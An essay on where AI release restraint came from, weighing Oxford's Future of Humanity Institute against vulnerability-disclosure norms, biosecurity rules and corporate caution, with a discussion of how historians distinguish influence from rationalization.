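# Where AI release restraint came from: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cybersecurity disclosure, biosecurity rules and corporate caution

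## The claim about Oxford's influence and its rivals

Release restraint is the practice of withholding, delaying or limiting access to an AI model, or to the research behind it, because of possible harm. It became publicly debated in February 2019, when the American laboratory OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text. Accounts of its origin differ. One is that it came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom led from 2005 to 2024. Others are that it came from the way computer-security researchers handle software flaws, from the controls on dangerous biological research that followed a dispute over bird-flu experiments in 2011–2012, or from companies' usual caution about their reputations.

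### What it means to release a model

Training a model produces its weights, a large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer. The developer can also publish or withhold the training code, the data, the test results and the paper that explains the method. Or it can keep everything, including the weights, and sell use of the model as a service, in which customers send requests to the developer's computers and receive only the answers.

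Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the generative systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access. The most closed systems, such as DeepMind's language model Gopher, were available only inside the company that built them. The second level is staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models from smallest to largest and watches for harm between steps. The next three levels are hosted access through a web page or chat program, access through a programming interface that lets customers build the model into their own software, and downloadable weights. The most open systems include those of the volunteer collective EleutherAI, which published its data and code as well as its weights.

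The main practical difference in this series is between hosting a model and letting people download it. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can monitor use, limit requests and block abusers, but it cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. In 2022 Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them twelve days after the service opened.

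Before 2019, machine-learning researchers took open publication for granted, at least as an ideal. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) points to the backlash against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a closed-access journal, and to the leading conferences that had begun to demand code and data from authors. Even *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient that defended OpenAI's decision, describes an "almost-universal perception" that access to AI is good in itself.

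Researchers were less open in practice than the ideal suggested. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few always published a system that others could simply run, and that many left out the data, code or model needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical and commercial reasons. Laboratories had therefore withheld work before 2019. OpenAI's decision that year was new mostly because it gave misuse by strangers as the reason and announced that reason publicly.

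Solaiman's chronology shows mostly open releases up to GPT-2 and a much larger number of limited ones after it, which fits a turning point in 2019. But the chronology starts in 2018, so it covers little more than a year before that point. The later models were also larger and more often made by big companies, and either change could have made releases less open without any influence from Oxford.

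### The institute

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur. The fullest inside account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a final report by Sandberg (2024), one of Bostrom's first hires. In the early years the staff worked mainly on the ethics of enhancing human abilities and on catastrophes that could end civilisation. They turned towards AI around 2011. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on the danger of machines far more capable than people, became a bestseller. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe arrived to set up a group on AI governance. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff.

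From 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, FHI's administrative home, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. The governance group left in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the university closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Sandberg says bureaucracy suffocated FHI, but also admits that the institute had neglected university politics. The journalist Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that, according to Bostrom, the university cited a lack of operational capacity. The university denied any link between the closure and a racist email Bostrom wrote in 1996. He had apologised for the email in 2023, and the university had accepted his apology as sincere.

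Several of FHI's ideas bear on publication. In a 2011 paper, Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which affects any group in which one member can act for everyone. Suppose that twenty laboratories hold the same dangerous result, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that members conform to the group's judgment or, better, build institutions to coordinate the decision. A laboratory that accepts this argument has a reason to withhold even a result it believes is harmless, which goes beyond ordinary prudence. Bostrom later wrote a paper on the strategic effects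 of openness in AI (2017), and FHI staff helped write a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that release restraint came from Oxford has three versions. In the necessity version, developers would not have restrained their releases without FHI's ideas. In the hastening version, they would have done so anyway, but later or in another form. In the vocabulary version, FHI supplied only the terms, and developers would have made the same decisions at the same time without it, for other reasons.

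These versions need different evidence. A single well-documented case of a developer that held back a model for fear of harm, without any influence from Oxford, would refute the necessity version as an account of the whole practice, though FHI might still have been necessary to some particular decision. The historian Quentin Skinner asked of any alleged influence whether the borrower could have found the idea elsewhere. The hastening version needs dates and some estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The vocabulary version only requires finding the words, but these can also appear in a rationalization, a reason that someone gives for a decision although it played no part in it.

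The closest statement to the necessity version is in *AI*, the University of Oxford's official impact case study for the 2021 round of the national exercise that grades British university research. The university claimed there that *Superintelligence* and FHI's other work had "led to" new policy, commercial and otherwise, on safety standards in developing and deploying AI. It cited a talk by Bostrom at DeepMind, a joint paper with a DeepMind researcher on AI systems that people can safely interrupt, and a 2020 report that OpenAI led and FHI researchers helped to write. OpenAI said it would adopt several of the report's recommendations. None of this evidence concerns withholding a model. The case study covers 2014 to 2020 but does not mention the GPT-2 decision, which was made in that period. Space was short and each claim needed corroboration, but a university has every incentive in such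 a document to mention a famous decision by a famous laboratory if it can show a connection.

GovAI was just as reticent closer to the event. Its annual report for 2019 lists OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement among publications by its research affiliates, because Miles Brundage, one of the announcement's seven authors, belonged to both organisations. In the report, GovAI claims no part in OpenAI's decision.

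Sympathetic outsiders tend to credit FHI with hastening AI governance. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, judges that without FHI the world would still have invented AI governance, but would have been "slower to wake up" to rogue and misused AI. In the same book, Bostrom says that FHI helped to accelerate humanity's ability to deliberate about such things, and that it is too early to say how this will turn out. Ough also notes that Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, praised *Superintelligence* in its early days, and suggests that he might have been less alert to the power of advanced AI had Bostrom described it less vividly. In that case, FHI would have hastened the building of the models as well as the worry about them.

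Even FHI's own final report, which Sandberg describes as neither unbiased nor complete, does not make the claim. Its chapter on AI governance twice calls the 2018 report on malicious use "influential", but does not credit that report or FHI with any laboratory's decision to hold back a model. Sandberg writes that the question of whether openness spreads dangerous capabilities became hotly debated after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and adds only that Bostrom's 2017 paper had laid out some of the key issues. He also concedes that FHI was not the only early actor on many topics, and that many of its associates did most of the field-building.

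The report also says, more suggestively, that FHI researchers helped other organisations think about their policies on information hazards. Sandberg does not name the organisations. If one was an AI laboratory, this advice is a way FHI could have hastened restraint. Such advice is usually private, so its absence from a public report is only weak evidence against the claim.

Plenty of testimony supports the vocabulary version of the claim, though the people who give it do not say that FHI supplied only vocabulary. Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar, marvelled at how much of the field's terminology began at the institute, and Sandberg lists information hazards and the unilateralist's curse among the concepts that have become almost commonplace. FHI's closing statement is more careful and says that the institute was "involved in the germination" of such ideas.

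Even this modest version of the claim is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2019. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, found that the conversation about publishing AI research had "heavily borrowed" its concepts from computer security. Both worked at FHI, so they were well placed to notice if the debate had used their own institute's terms. Their evidence is mostly public statements and interviews about language models, which makes it much better evidence of how people argued than of why OpenAI acted.

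FHI's opponents do not dispute its reach. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, the philosopher Crary (2026) criticises effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Crary traces the movement's roots to earlier discussions of advanced AI, and notes that Toby Ord, one of its founders, was working with Bostrom by 2006. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* attacks the view, common among people with ties to FHI, that threats to the survival of civilisation should take priority. Carla Cremer, once a research scholar at FHI, told Ough that the institute's research might have had an impact but that a good part of it was of low quality and maybe even harmful. These critics discuss a worldview and its effect on donors and researchers, but not whether any laboratory then kept a model back. They also share a bias with FHI's admirers,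 since both groups have reason to make FHI look important.

### What each explanation predicts

If the Oxford explanation is right, we would expect restraint to appear after FHI's ideas had circulated, and first at laboratories that employed or consulted its people. We would also expect defenders of restraint to talk about information hazards and the risk that one publisher undoes everyone else's caution, and sometimes to withhold a model they do not think very dangerous. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that someone who expects much more harmful systems soon may want to develop a publication norm (a shared expectation about what is published, when and to whom) before it is strictly needed. People who study the long-term future for a living are more likely than most to reason this way.

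Computer security offers an older pattern. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can publish the details at once, so that users can protect themselves and vendors must act. This is called full disclosure. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the researcher instead reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it, and publishes after a fix or a deadline. If AI developers copied coordinated disclosure, their delays should be fairly short and end in publication, and people who can build defences should get access early. Developers should talk about attackers, defenders and patches, or about "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. Staff with a security background should be prominent, and models that can find software flaws should be the obvious candidates for restriction. Security language alone would not show that developers copied the practice, because Shevlane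 and Dafoe show that OpenAI's critics also drew on security, chiefly to argue for prompt release.

Biologists have stricter habits. After two laboratories made the H5N1 bird-flu virus spread between ferrets, the United States government began to single out "dual-use research of concern", life-science research that someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm, for special review. If AI restraint came from biology, it should involve formal review, preferably before the work begins, and graded levels of risk like those that specialist bodies assign to micro-organisms. It should appear only once models can give real help with pathogens, and at developers that employ biosecurity specialists. It should also last, because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, some viruses have no vaccine, whereas a patch can close a software flaw within weeks. But FHI had a biosecurity team, which applied the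 idea of information hazards to biotechnology, so biological caution could have reached AI laboratories through Oxford. In that case FHI passed the caution on but did not originate it.

The most ordinary explanation is corporate risk management. Companies withhold what might embarrass them, bring lawsuits or help a competitor, and they did so long before anyone worried about superintelligence. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote a 2019 statement in which Google says it generally shares its research but first reviews the potential for abuse and weighs the benefits against the downsides. If risk management is the main cause, restraint should follow commercial value and past scandals. Firms with a brand to protect should show restraint whether or not they have contacts in Oxford, while small groups with no product should keep publishing. The firms should cite quality, law and reputation, or give no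 reason, and any appeal to catastrophe may be a rationalization.

Solaiman's survey fits this fairly well. Google and DeepMind appeared most often among the closed systems, and smaller organisations founded on openness appeared most often among the open ones. But language models with fewer than six billion parameters were generally open and more powerful ones tended to be closed, which is also what a developer who sincerely feared misuse would do.

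These explanations can all be true, even of a single decision. For example, a researcher who learned at Oxford to worry about misuse might use a phrase from computer security to propose a delay that the company's lawyers wanted anyway. If the lawyers' wish was enough to cause the delay, FHI was not necessary to it, though FHI may have determined how long it lasted and on what terms it ended. Different explanations may also apply to different cases, with security customs governing models that can break into software and biosecurity rules governing models that can help with viruses.

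## How historians tell influence from later justification

Two people may hold the same idea because one took it from the other, both took it from someone else, or each thought of it alone. Historians of ideas have often assumed the first explanation without ruling out the other two. Dunn (1968), in *The Identity of the History of Ideas*, complained that much of the history of political thought consisted of noting which passages in great books reminded the historian of passages in other great books. Dunn's Cambridge contemporary Quentin Skinner turned this kind of complaint into a set of conditions for showing influence.

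### Skinner's conditions

Skinner (1969) argued in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* that before saying A influenced B, a historian must show that B knew A's work, could not have found the idea in any other writer, and could not have reached it independently.

The two ideas must also really be the same. Skinner's example is Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer who distinguished the executive role of a ruler from the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars have debated whether Marsilius founded the doctrine of the separation of powers. But that doctrine is about protecting political freedom, and it rests on a reading of Roman history that nobody proposed until some two centuries after he died. Marsilius was adapting Aristotle and was not discussing freedom. Similarly, an AI developer who calls a model "hazardous" may not have read Bostrom.

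Few claims of influence meet these conditions. Skinner judged that two standard ones, Hobbes's influence on Locke and Bolingbroke's on Burke, fail, and noted that Locke never explicitly discusses Hobbes. The Oxford claim would do well on acquaintance, since *Superintelligence* was a bestseller and anyone in the field could have read it. It would do badly on the other conditions, because security researchers and biologists had argued for years about when to publish, and the idea of not handing out something dangerous is simple enough for anyone to think of independently.

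### Can anyone meet them?

Some critics conclude that historians cannot tell influence from later justification. Hyrkkänen (1983), in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish critique of the search for influences, argues that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. The test case is Eduard Bernstein, a German Marxist who moved to London in 1888 and regularly attended the lectures of the Fabian Society, a group of English socialists who wanted to reform the state rather than overthrow it. By the late 1890s Bernstein was arguing for much the same thing, as his friend Friedrich Engels had feared he would. When the quarrel over Bernstein's "revisionism" broke out, the Fabians proudly claimed some of the credit for it, and his German opponents blamed them for it.

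The evidence that the Fabians influenced Bernstein looks about as good as a historian could hope for, but it doesn't rule out that he reached his views independently. The doctrines were similar, the Fabians had theirs first, and Bernstein undoubtedly knew them. However, reformist socialism was common at the time, and two scholars who argued for Fabian influence also found reasons for doubt. Bo Gustafsson showed that many others had held views like Bernstein's before him. Herbert Frei compared the two bodies of doctrine in detail and thought that Bernstein could have become a revisionist without ever meeting a Fabian, though he still went on to measure how far the Fabians had influenced him.

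Hyrkkänen raises a further and perhaps more important objection. Even if a historian could prove the influence, it would not explain why Bernstein took up these ideas and ignored the many others he met in London. Hyrkkänen prefers to treat ideas as answers to problems, as people usually treat inventions. Bernstein and the Fabians may have thought alike because they faced similar questions. For AI, this suggests asking first what worried a developer when it withheld a model, and only then what its staff had read, since two laboratories with the same worry might well arrive at the same policy.

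It would help to know how often people reach the same idea independently. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy describes how the researcher Michaël Bikard searched a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers for pairs that other papers habitually cite together, and found 10,927 pairs that seem to report the same discovery. Clancy warns that the database is a poor guide to how common independent discovery is, so the low count doesn't show that it is rare. A finding in biochemistry is also much harder to reach than the idea of keeping a dangerous model private.

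Defenders of influence reply that the critics ask for too much. Browning (2010), in *Agency and Influence in the History of Political Thought*, grants that Skinner identified real problems but denies that they count decisively against the notion of influence. Skinner has also used the notion himself. Hyrkkänen points out that in 1978 Skinner described Renaissance political theorists as influenced by Stoic values. In an interview by Koikkalainen and Syrjämäki (2002), *On Encountering the Past*, Skinner called much of the 1969 essay ill-judged and named the philosopher R. G. Collingwood as probably the most immediate and powerful influence on his own early work. He also wondered whether Collingwood had influenced the philosopher J. L. Austin, because Austin must have been a student at Oxford when Collingwood was a professor there. The conditions were supposed to prevent this kind of inference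 from proximity, though Skinner offered it only as a possibility.

Other historians have replied by example. Francis Oakley spent about forty years studying the theory that a general council of the church could overrule the pope, and its later effect on ideas of constitutional government. Fasolt (2001), in *Voluntarism and Conciliarism in the Work of Francis Oakley*, judges the claim of lasting influence true. Oakley supported it by tracing, step by step, how the theory was passed on by people such as John Major and Jacques Almain, who carried it into the sixteenth century. He did not prove that later writers could have found the theory nowhere else.

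Other fields use lower standards. In copyright cases, American courts ask whether the defendant had access to the earlier work. An opinion reproduced by GW Law requires a "reasonable possibility" of access, which is more than a bare possibility. Under the corporate receipt doctrine, one employee's possession of the work can count for the whole company. In *Verbal Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation edition, 2025), the psychologist B. F. Skinner asked for evidence that a supposed borrower could have read the original and that the similar words were "not probable for other reasons".

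Historians cannot rule out every other route by which OpenAI might have come to withhold a model, but they can often say which routes are likely. Quentin Skinner's conditions are therefore more useful if they require other explanations to be improbable rather than impossible, because some answers can then be better supported than others.

### Testing causes within one case

Political scientists face the same difficulty when they try to explain a single war or treaty, which they cannot rerun with one factor removed. Their method is process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, chosen and analysed in light of particular hypotheses. The evidence comes from inside the case, often from the sequence of events. Collier distinguishes four tests that use this evidence, according to whether passing is necessary,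 sufficient, both or neither for accepting a hypothesis.

Straw-in-the-wind evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish influence. For example, FHI's influence on a laboratory is slightly more plausible if one of the laboratory's researchers once attended a talk at FHI, and slightly less plausible if none did.

A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing does not confirm it. If FHI's ideas caused a decision, somebody involved in it must have encountered them beforehand, directly or at second hand. Proof that nobody had would rule out the hypothesis, but proof of exposure would not confirm it, because people read many things that they never act on.

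Smoking-gun evidence is sufficient to establish influence but not necessary. An example would be an internal memo in which someone used an FHI paper to argue for withholding a model, along with a reply from the head of the laboratory agreeing for that reason. Few decisions leave such a record, so its absence only moderately weakens the hypothesis that the paper influenced the decision.

A doubly decisive test is both necessary and sufficient, so passing it confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others. Passing might require complete minutes of every discussion, showing that the managers intended to publish, changed their minds after hearing one argument, and considered nothing else. BetterEvaluation, an online guide for people who assess public programmes, says such evidence is rarely available, and it is even rarer for a private company.

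Collier warns against taking the categories rigidly, since one researcher may treat a piece of evidence as a hoop and another may treat it as a straw in the wind. The political scientist Mahoney adds that hoops and smoking guns become straws in the wind when the inference is in considerable doubt. For example, the memo above is much weaker evidence if its author was a junior employee and nobody knows who read it.

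One of Collier's examples also concerns restraint with a dangerous technology. In 1999 Nina Tannenwald asked why the United States had not used nuclear weapons again after the Second World War, and argued that horror at their first use had grown into a taboo. Before testing this against other explanations, she had to establish that the horror had existed, how widespread it was, and that it amounted to a taboo. Historians of release restraint similarly need to establish that there was a publication norm before asking whether FHI caused it. If a few laboratories each held back a model for their own reasons, there would be no shared norm for FHI to have caused.

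### An example with numbers

The four tests are cruder than they need to be, because evidence is seldom strictly necessary or strictly sufficient. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer work that treats both as matters of degree, using Bayes' theorem. The theorem says how far a piece of evidence should change one's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if its rival is true)

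Suppose a company has withheld a model, and either ideas from Oxford or ordinary corporate caution caused the decision. A historian who knows the company starts with a probability of 30 per cent for Oxford and 70 per cent for caution. These numbers are invented.

The company says in its announcement that it fears misuse. If Oxford's ideas had moved the company, the probability that it would say this is perhaps 90 per cent. If the company was worried about its reputation, it would also want to look responsible, so the probability is again 90 per cent. The historian multiplies the starting odds of 30 to 70 by 90 ÷ 90, which is 1, so the probability of the Oxford explanation stays at 30 per cent. Ten more announcements of the same kind would not change it.

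Suppose the historian finds a private memo, written before the decision, that argues from the unilateralist's curse. Even if the Oxford explanation is right, the chance that such a memo was written and survived is low, say 20 per cent. If the caution explanation is right, the chance is perhaps 1 per cent. The memo is therefore 20 times as likely under the Oxford explanation, so the odds in its favour rise from 30/70 to 30/70 × 20, or about 8.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 90 per cent.

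The table gives the same calculation for three pieces of evidence, each taken separately and starting from 30 per cent.

| Evidence | Probability if Oxford is right | Probability if caution is right | Oxford explanation if the evidence is there | Oxford explanation if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement mentions misuse | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Managers had read *Superintelligence* | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
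| Earlier memo uses the unilateralist's curse | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

Whether the managers had read the book is roughly a hoop test. Learning that they had makes the Oxford explanation only slightly more likely, because so many people had read it, but learning that they had not makes it much less likely. The memo would be a smoking gun, so finding it would be strong evidence for the explanation, while failing to find it lowers the probability by only four percentage points. If the company's files are closed, the drop is even smaller, since nobody would have seen the memo even if it existed.

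Evidence favors influence over later justification only to the extent that it is more probable if the influence was real. Much of what people cite for FHI's influence, such as public worry about misuse, they would also expect to see if FHI had never existed.

The example unrealistically allows only two explanations and treats them as mutually exclusive. Collier notes in the addendum that rival explanations can also overlap or operate together, and cites Sherry Zaks's classification of these relationships. If both explanations may be partly right, the historian needs a third hypothesis that combines them, and evidence for one no longer automatically counts against the other.

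### Rivals, conduits and double causes

A rival cause produces the outcome by a route of its own. A conduit passes on a cause that began elsewhere. Suppose that FHI's biosecurity researchers learned caution from the dispute over bird flu and taught it to people at an AI laboratory:

bird-flu dispute → FHI → AI laboratory → withheld model

Here FHI passed on an idea that began elsewhere, as Major and Almain did with the theory of church councils. Evidence that the caution came from biology counts against the claim that FHI originated the idea, but not against the claim that FHI passed it on, because biology and FHI are links in the same chain of influence. FHI may still have been necessary, if the laboratory would not have met the idea in any other way.

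The arrows could also run differently. The laboratory might have learned from biologists directly, while FHI separately did the same:

FHI ← bird-flu dispute → AI laboratory → withheld model

FHI and the laboratory would then sound alike although neither had influenced the other. To tell this apart from the chain, a historian needs to know who spoke to whom and when. It also helps to look for anything FHI added. Bird-flu researchers didn't need FHI to make them worry about dangerous publications, but the name "unilateralist's curse" came from Bostrom and his co-authors. A laboratory that used it had probably learned it from them or their readers.

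A different problem is overdetermination, where two causes were both present and either would have been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a company's researchers would have insisted on withholding a model because they feared misuse, and its lawyers would have insisted because they feared lawsuits. The company would have withheld the model even if only one group had insisted. The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. By that test neither group caused the decision, although together they plainly did. If the company would have released the model unless both groups objected, the decision would not be overdetermined, because each group's objection would have been necessary.

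Frei's view of Bernstein comes close to overdetermination, if the Fabians did influence Bernstein and the conditions of the time would have made him a revisionist anyway. Describing the outcome more precisely helps in such cases. A developer's decision to withhold a model may be overdetermined, but a decision to withhold it for six months and then publish it with a study of misuse is not, since lawyers alone would hardly have asked for the study.

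### Reasons given before and after

A developer that withholds a model usually explains why, but the explanation may be a rationalization. Private documents from before the decision are better evidence of its reasons than public ones from after it. Someone writing beforehand does not know how the press will react or which reasons will sound best a year later, so they cannot adjust the story to fit. A public statement also has to satisfy customers, journalists and regulators, so a company is likely to give a respectable reason whether or not it was the real one. Colleagues trying to settle a question in private need arguments that persuade one another, including unflattering ones about cost and competitors.

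The rule has exceptions. People also posture in private, and a manager who expects lawyers to read the files may write with them in mind. A company that publishes some of its old emails will tend to choose ones that help its case. A public statement can be strong evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest. Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* lists "confessions" alongside smoking guns as typical evidence for causal claims. If a company announced a fear of misuse and later admitted that the model did not work well, the admission would deserve more weight than the announcement.

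Interviews are after-the-fact evidence too, even when they are private and the person is honest. Skinner began his interview with Koikkalainen and Syrjämäki by warning how easy it is to tidy up the historical record, or even invent it unintentionally, and he admitted wanting to describe his career as a smooth progression. Memory is also poor evidence of where an idea came from. Buccafusco (2023), in *There's No Such Thing as Independent Creation*, argues that the copyright doctrine of independent creation rests on assumptions about memory that psychologists have discarded. Keane (1988), in *More Theses on the Philosophy of History*, objects that people do not always know the full significance of what they say, because some of its meaning can be unconscious.

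Bernstein insisted that English Fabianism had not been the model for his revisionism, but his denial may settle little. Scholars who believed otherwise replied that he protested too often to be convincing, or that admitting to foreign ideas would have ruined him in German socialist politics. They may be right, but if historians treat an admission as proof of influence and a denial as proof of something to hide, no testimony could ever count against their theory. According to Hyrkkänen, Skinner concluded in 1966 that there seems to be no way to turn testimony about intellectual relationships into evidence of the relationships themselves.

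This goes too far for recent events, where witnesses can often supply details that historians can check. Interviews with OpenAI staff about GPT-2, for instance, are better evidence of who attended a meeting and which documents circulated there than of what finally persuaded everyone.

### Why insincere reasons still matter

In 1940, the American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued against dismissing a stated reason just because it looks like a rationalization. He treated motives as words that people use when asked to account for what they did. Each social setting has its own vocabulary of acceptable motives, so a reason that satisfies a board of directors might be unacceptable in a monastery. Knowing this, people may ask themselves before acting what they could say if challenged, and drop the plan if they have no good answer. An acceptable justification can therefore be one of the causes of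 an action, even if the person mainly wanted something else.

Skinner made a related argument about politicians. To make a questionable action look legitimate, a politician must describe it in moral terms that the audience already accepts. Not every action fits such terms, so the politician has to trim the project until it does. In the 2002 interview Skinner concluded that these vocabularies constrain what people can legitimise and therefore what they can do, and he thought his side had won that debate. His example was the opposition to Robert Walpole, the British prime minister, in the 1720s and 1730s. Its leader, Bolingbroke, may have wanted only power, but because he claimed to act from patriotism, he had to choose issues on which a patriot could oppose the government.

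The same could happen to an AI company. It might withhold a model to keep a lead over its competitors but say that it fears misuse. If it then sold the model to anyone who would pay a month later, people would ask why the model was no longer dangerous. To avoid that question, the company may test for misuse, vet its customers or delay the next model as well. The fear of misuse would be a rationalization of the first decision but part of the cause of the later ones. So even if FHI supplied only vocabulary in 2019, that vocabulary could have made developers more cautious later. This also needs evidence, and the best would be a case in which a company gave up something valuable to stay consistent with what it had said.

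### A checklist for the cases

1. What did the developer withhold, from whom and for how long, and had it planned to publish?
2. Had the people who made the decision met the idea beforehand, and from whom did they get it?
3. Could they have found it elsewhere, or worked it out from the problem in front of them?
4. How probable would the same evidence be if a rival explanation were true?
5. Which documents predate the decision, and whom was each writer trying to persuade?
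6. Without the supposed cause, would the decision have come at the same time and in the same form?
7. Did the reason the developer gave limit what it did next?

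## Software vulnerability disclosure and what AI took from it

By the time OpenAI withheld GPT-2, computer-security researchers had been arguing for thirty years about when to publish dangerous findings. People in AI could have found a precedent there without reading Bostrom. It was not obviously a good precedent, because the security researchers' rules grew out of the specific problem of getting companies to fix their products before criminals exploited them.

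### From the Morris worm to the 90-day deadline

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled perhaps a tenth of the machines on the internet. The people trying to stop it had no agreed way to reach one another. Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone who found a flaw could now report it to CERT, which told the vendor (the company or group that maintained the software) and usually published a warning only when a patch was ready.

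CERT at first set no deadline, and some vendors left flaws open for months or years while their customers knew nothing. Impatient researchers turned to mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which Scott Chasin started in 1993. Subscribers posted flaws in full, sometimes with a program that exploited them. Supporters of full disclosure argued that criminals already traded flaws among themselves and that vendors fixed only the flaws that embarrassed them. Vendors replied that most attackers could not find flaws on their own and relied on what others posted. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called full disclosure "information anarchy" in a 2001 essay.

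The first written disclosure policies were compromises. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published the RFPolicy, whose second version gave a vendor five working days to answer a report before the finder could go public. The same year CERT announced that it would publish vulnerabilities after 45 days, with or without a patch. In 2002 Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed a "responsible disclosure" process to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, but withdrew it after members objected that setting such rules was not the group's job.

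The word "responsible" was contentious because it implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, an engineer at Google, published a flaw in Windows five days after reporting it, and a public quarrel followed. The next month Microsoft proposed the name "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, published in 2014, covers how vendors should receive reports and issue warnings but sets no time limit for the patch. In July 2014 Google founded Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software and publishes them after 90 days even if the vendor has not fixed them.

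Most people in these disputes agreed that the finder should publish eventually. They disagreed about how long to wait and who should decide.

### A Windows flaw, October 2014 to January 2015

One of Project Zero's first public quarrels shows how the deadline works. It was over a flaw in Windows 8.1 that let someone with an ordinary account gain more control over the computer than the account allowed.

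- **Day 0, 13 October 2014.** Project Zero reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, and the 90 days began.
- **Day 29, 11 November.** Microsoft said it planned a fix for February 2015 and asked whether that would be a problem. Google answered that the deadline was the same for every vendor and would expire on 11 January.
- **Day 59, 11 December.** Microsoft said it now expected to have the fix in January.
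- **Day 90, 11 January 2015.** Google published the report. Microsoft had asked it to wait two more days, until the regular monthly update. Chris Betz, who led Microsoft's security response team, complained that the decision felt less like a principle than a "gotcha".
- **Day 92, 13 January.** Microsoft released the fix.

For two days, attackers could read about a flaw that Windows users could not yet fix. But the deadline had probably brought the fix forward by about a month. In February, Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that had already scheduled a patch.

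Secrecy is harder to keep when many vendors share a flaw. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found one in the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The affected vendors met in private in March and released their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details until a conference in August, so that people had time to install the patches. Those who had agreed to keep the secret had done so for months, but 13 days after the release made the flaw's existence public, another researcher publicly guessed the details.

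### Does publication make vendors faster?

The economists Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested the main argument for disclosure in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that then ran Bugtraq, to find the dates when each flaw became public and each vendor patched it. They then compared how likely a vendor that had not yet released a patch was to do so at any given moment before disclosure and after it.

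Disclosure multiplied a vendor's chance of releasing a patch on any given day by nearly two and a half. If that chance were 1 per cent while the flaw was secret (an invented figure), half of vendors would have patched after about 69 days. At 2.5 per cent, half would have patched after about 27 days. The study also found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner, that open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones, and that vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT had disclosed the flaw.

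Nobody assigned flaws to early or late disclosure at random, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of flaw that become public early. For example, a finder may publish sooner because a flaw is easy to fix. Project Zero's record suggests the same effect but has no comparison group. Ryan Schoen's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) reports that vendors fixed 351 of the 376 flaws the team sent them under the standard deadline between 2019 and 2021. The average fix time fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021.

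Faster patches do not always reduce attacks. In a 2006 study of attacks on decoy computers, Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang found that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a flaw that had been secret until then. A patch shows attackers where to look and protects only the people who install it. On balance, the evidence supports publishing software flaws after a delay, but that conclusion depends on there being a vendor who can fix the flaw and dislikes bad publicity.

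### When the dangerous thing is a model

When a model can write propaganda, the people at risk are newspaper readers, voters and website owners, and no vendor can send them an update that makes them immune to false text. There is also no natural deadline for disclosure, because nobody is working on a fix that will be finished in 90 days.

Shevlane and Dafoe's central objection in 2020 was that people in AI were adopting security researchers' conclusions along with their concepts. OpenAI had called its release plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and the makers of Grover and CTRL, two text generators similar to OpenAI's, had used security arguments to justify publishing their models. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but this depends on facts about software that may not hold for AI.

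They first asked how much a publication helps attackers. It helps little if attackers would have discovered the same thing anyway, or if they lack the skill and money to use it. It most helps attackers who can apply the finding but could not have made it themselves. Who benefits therefore depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific idea helps skilled groups that had nearly reached it themselves, while a trained model's weights help people who could not afford to train the model.

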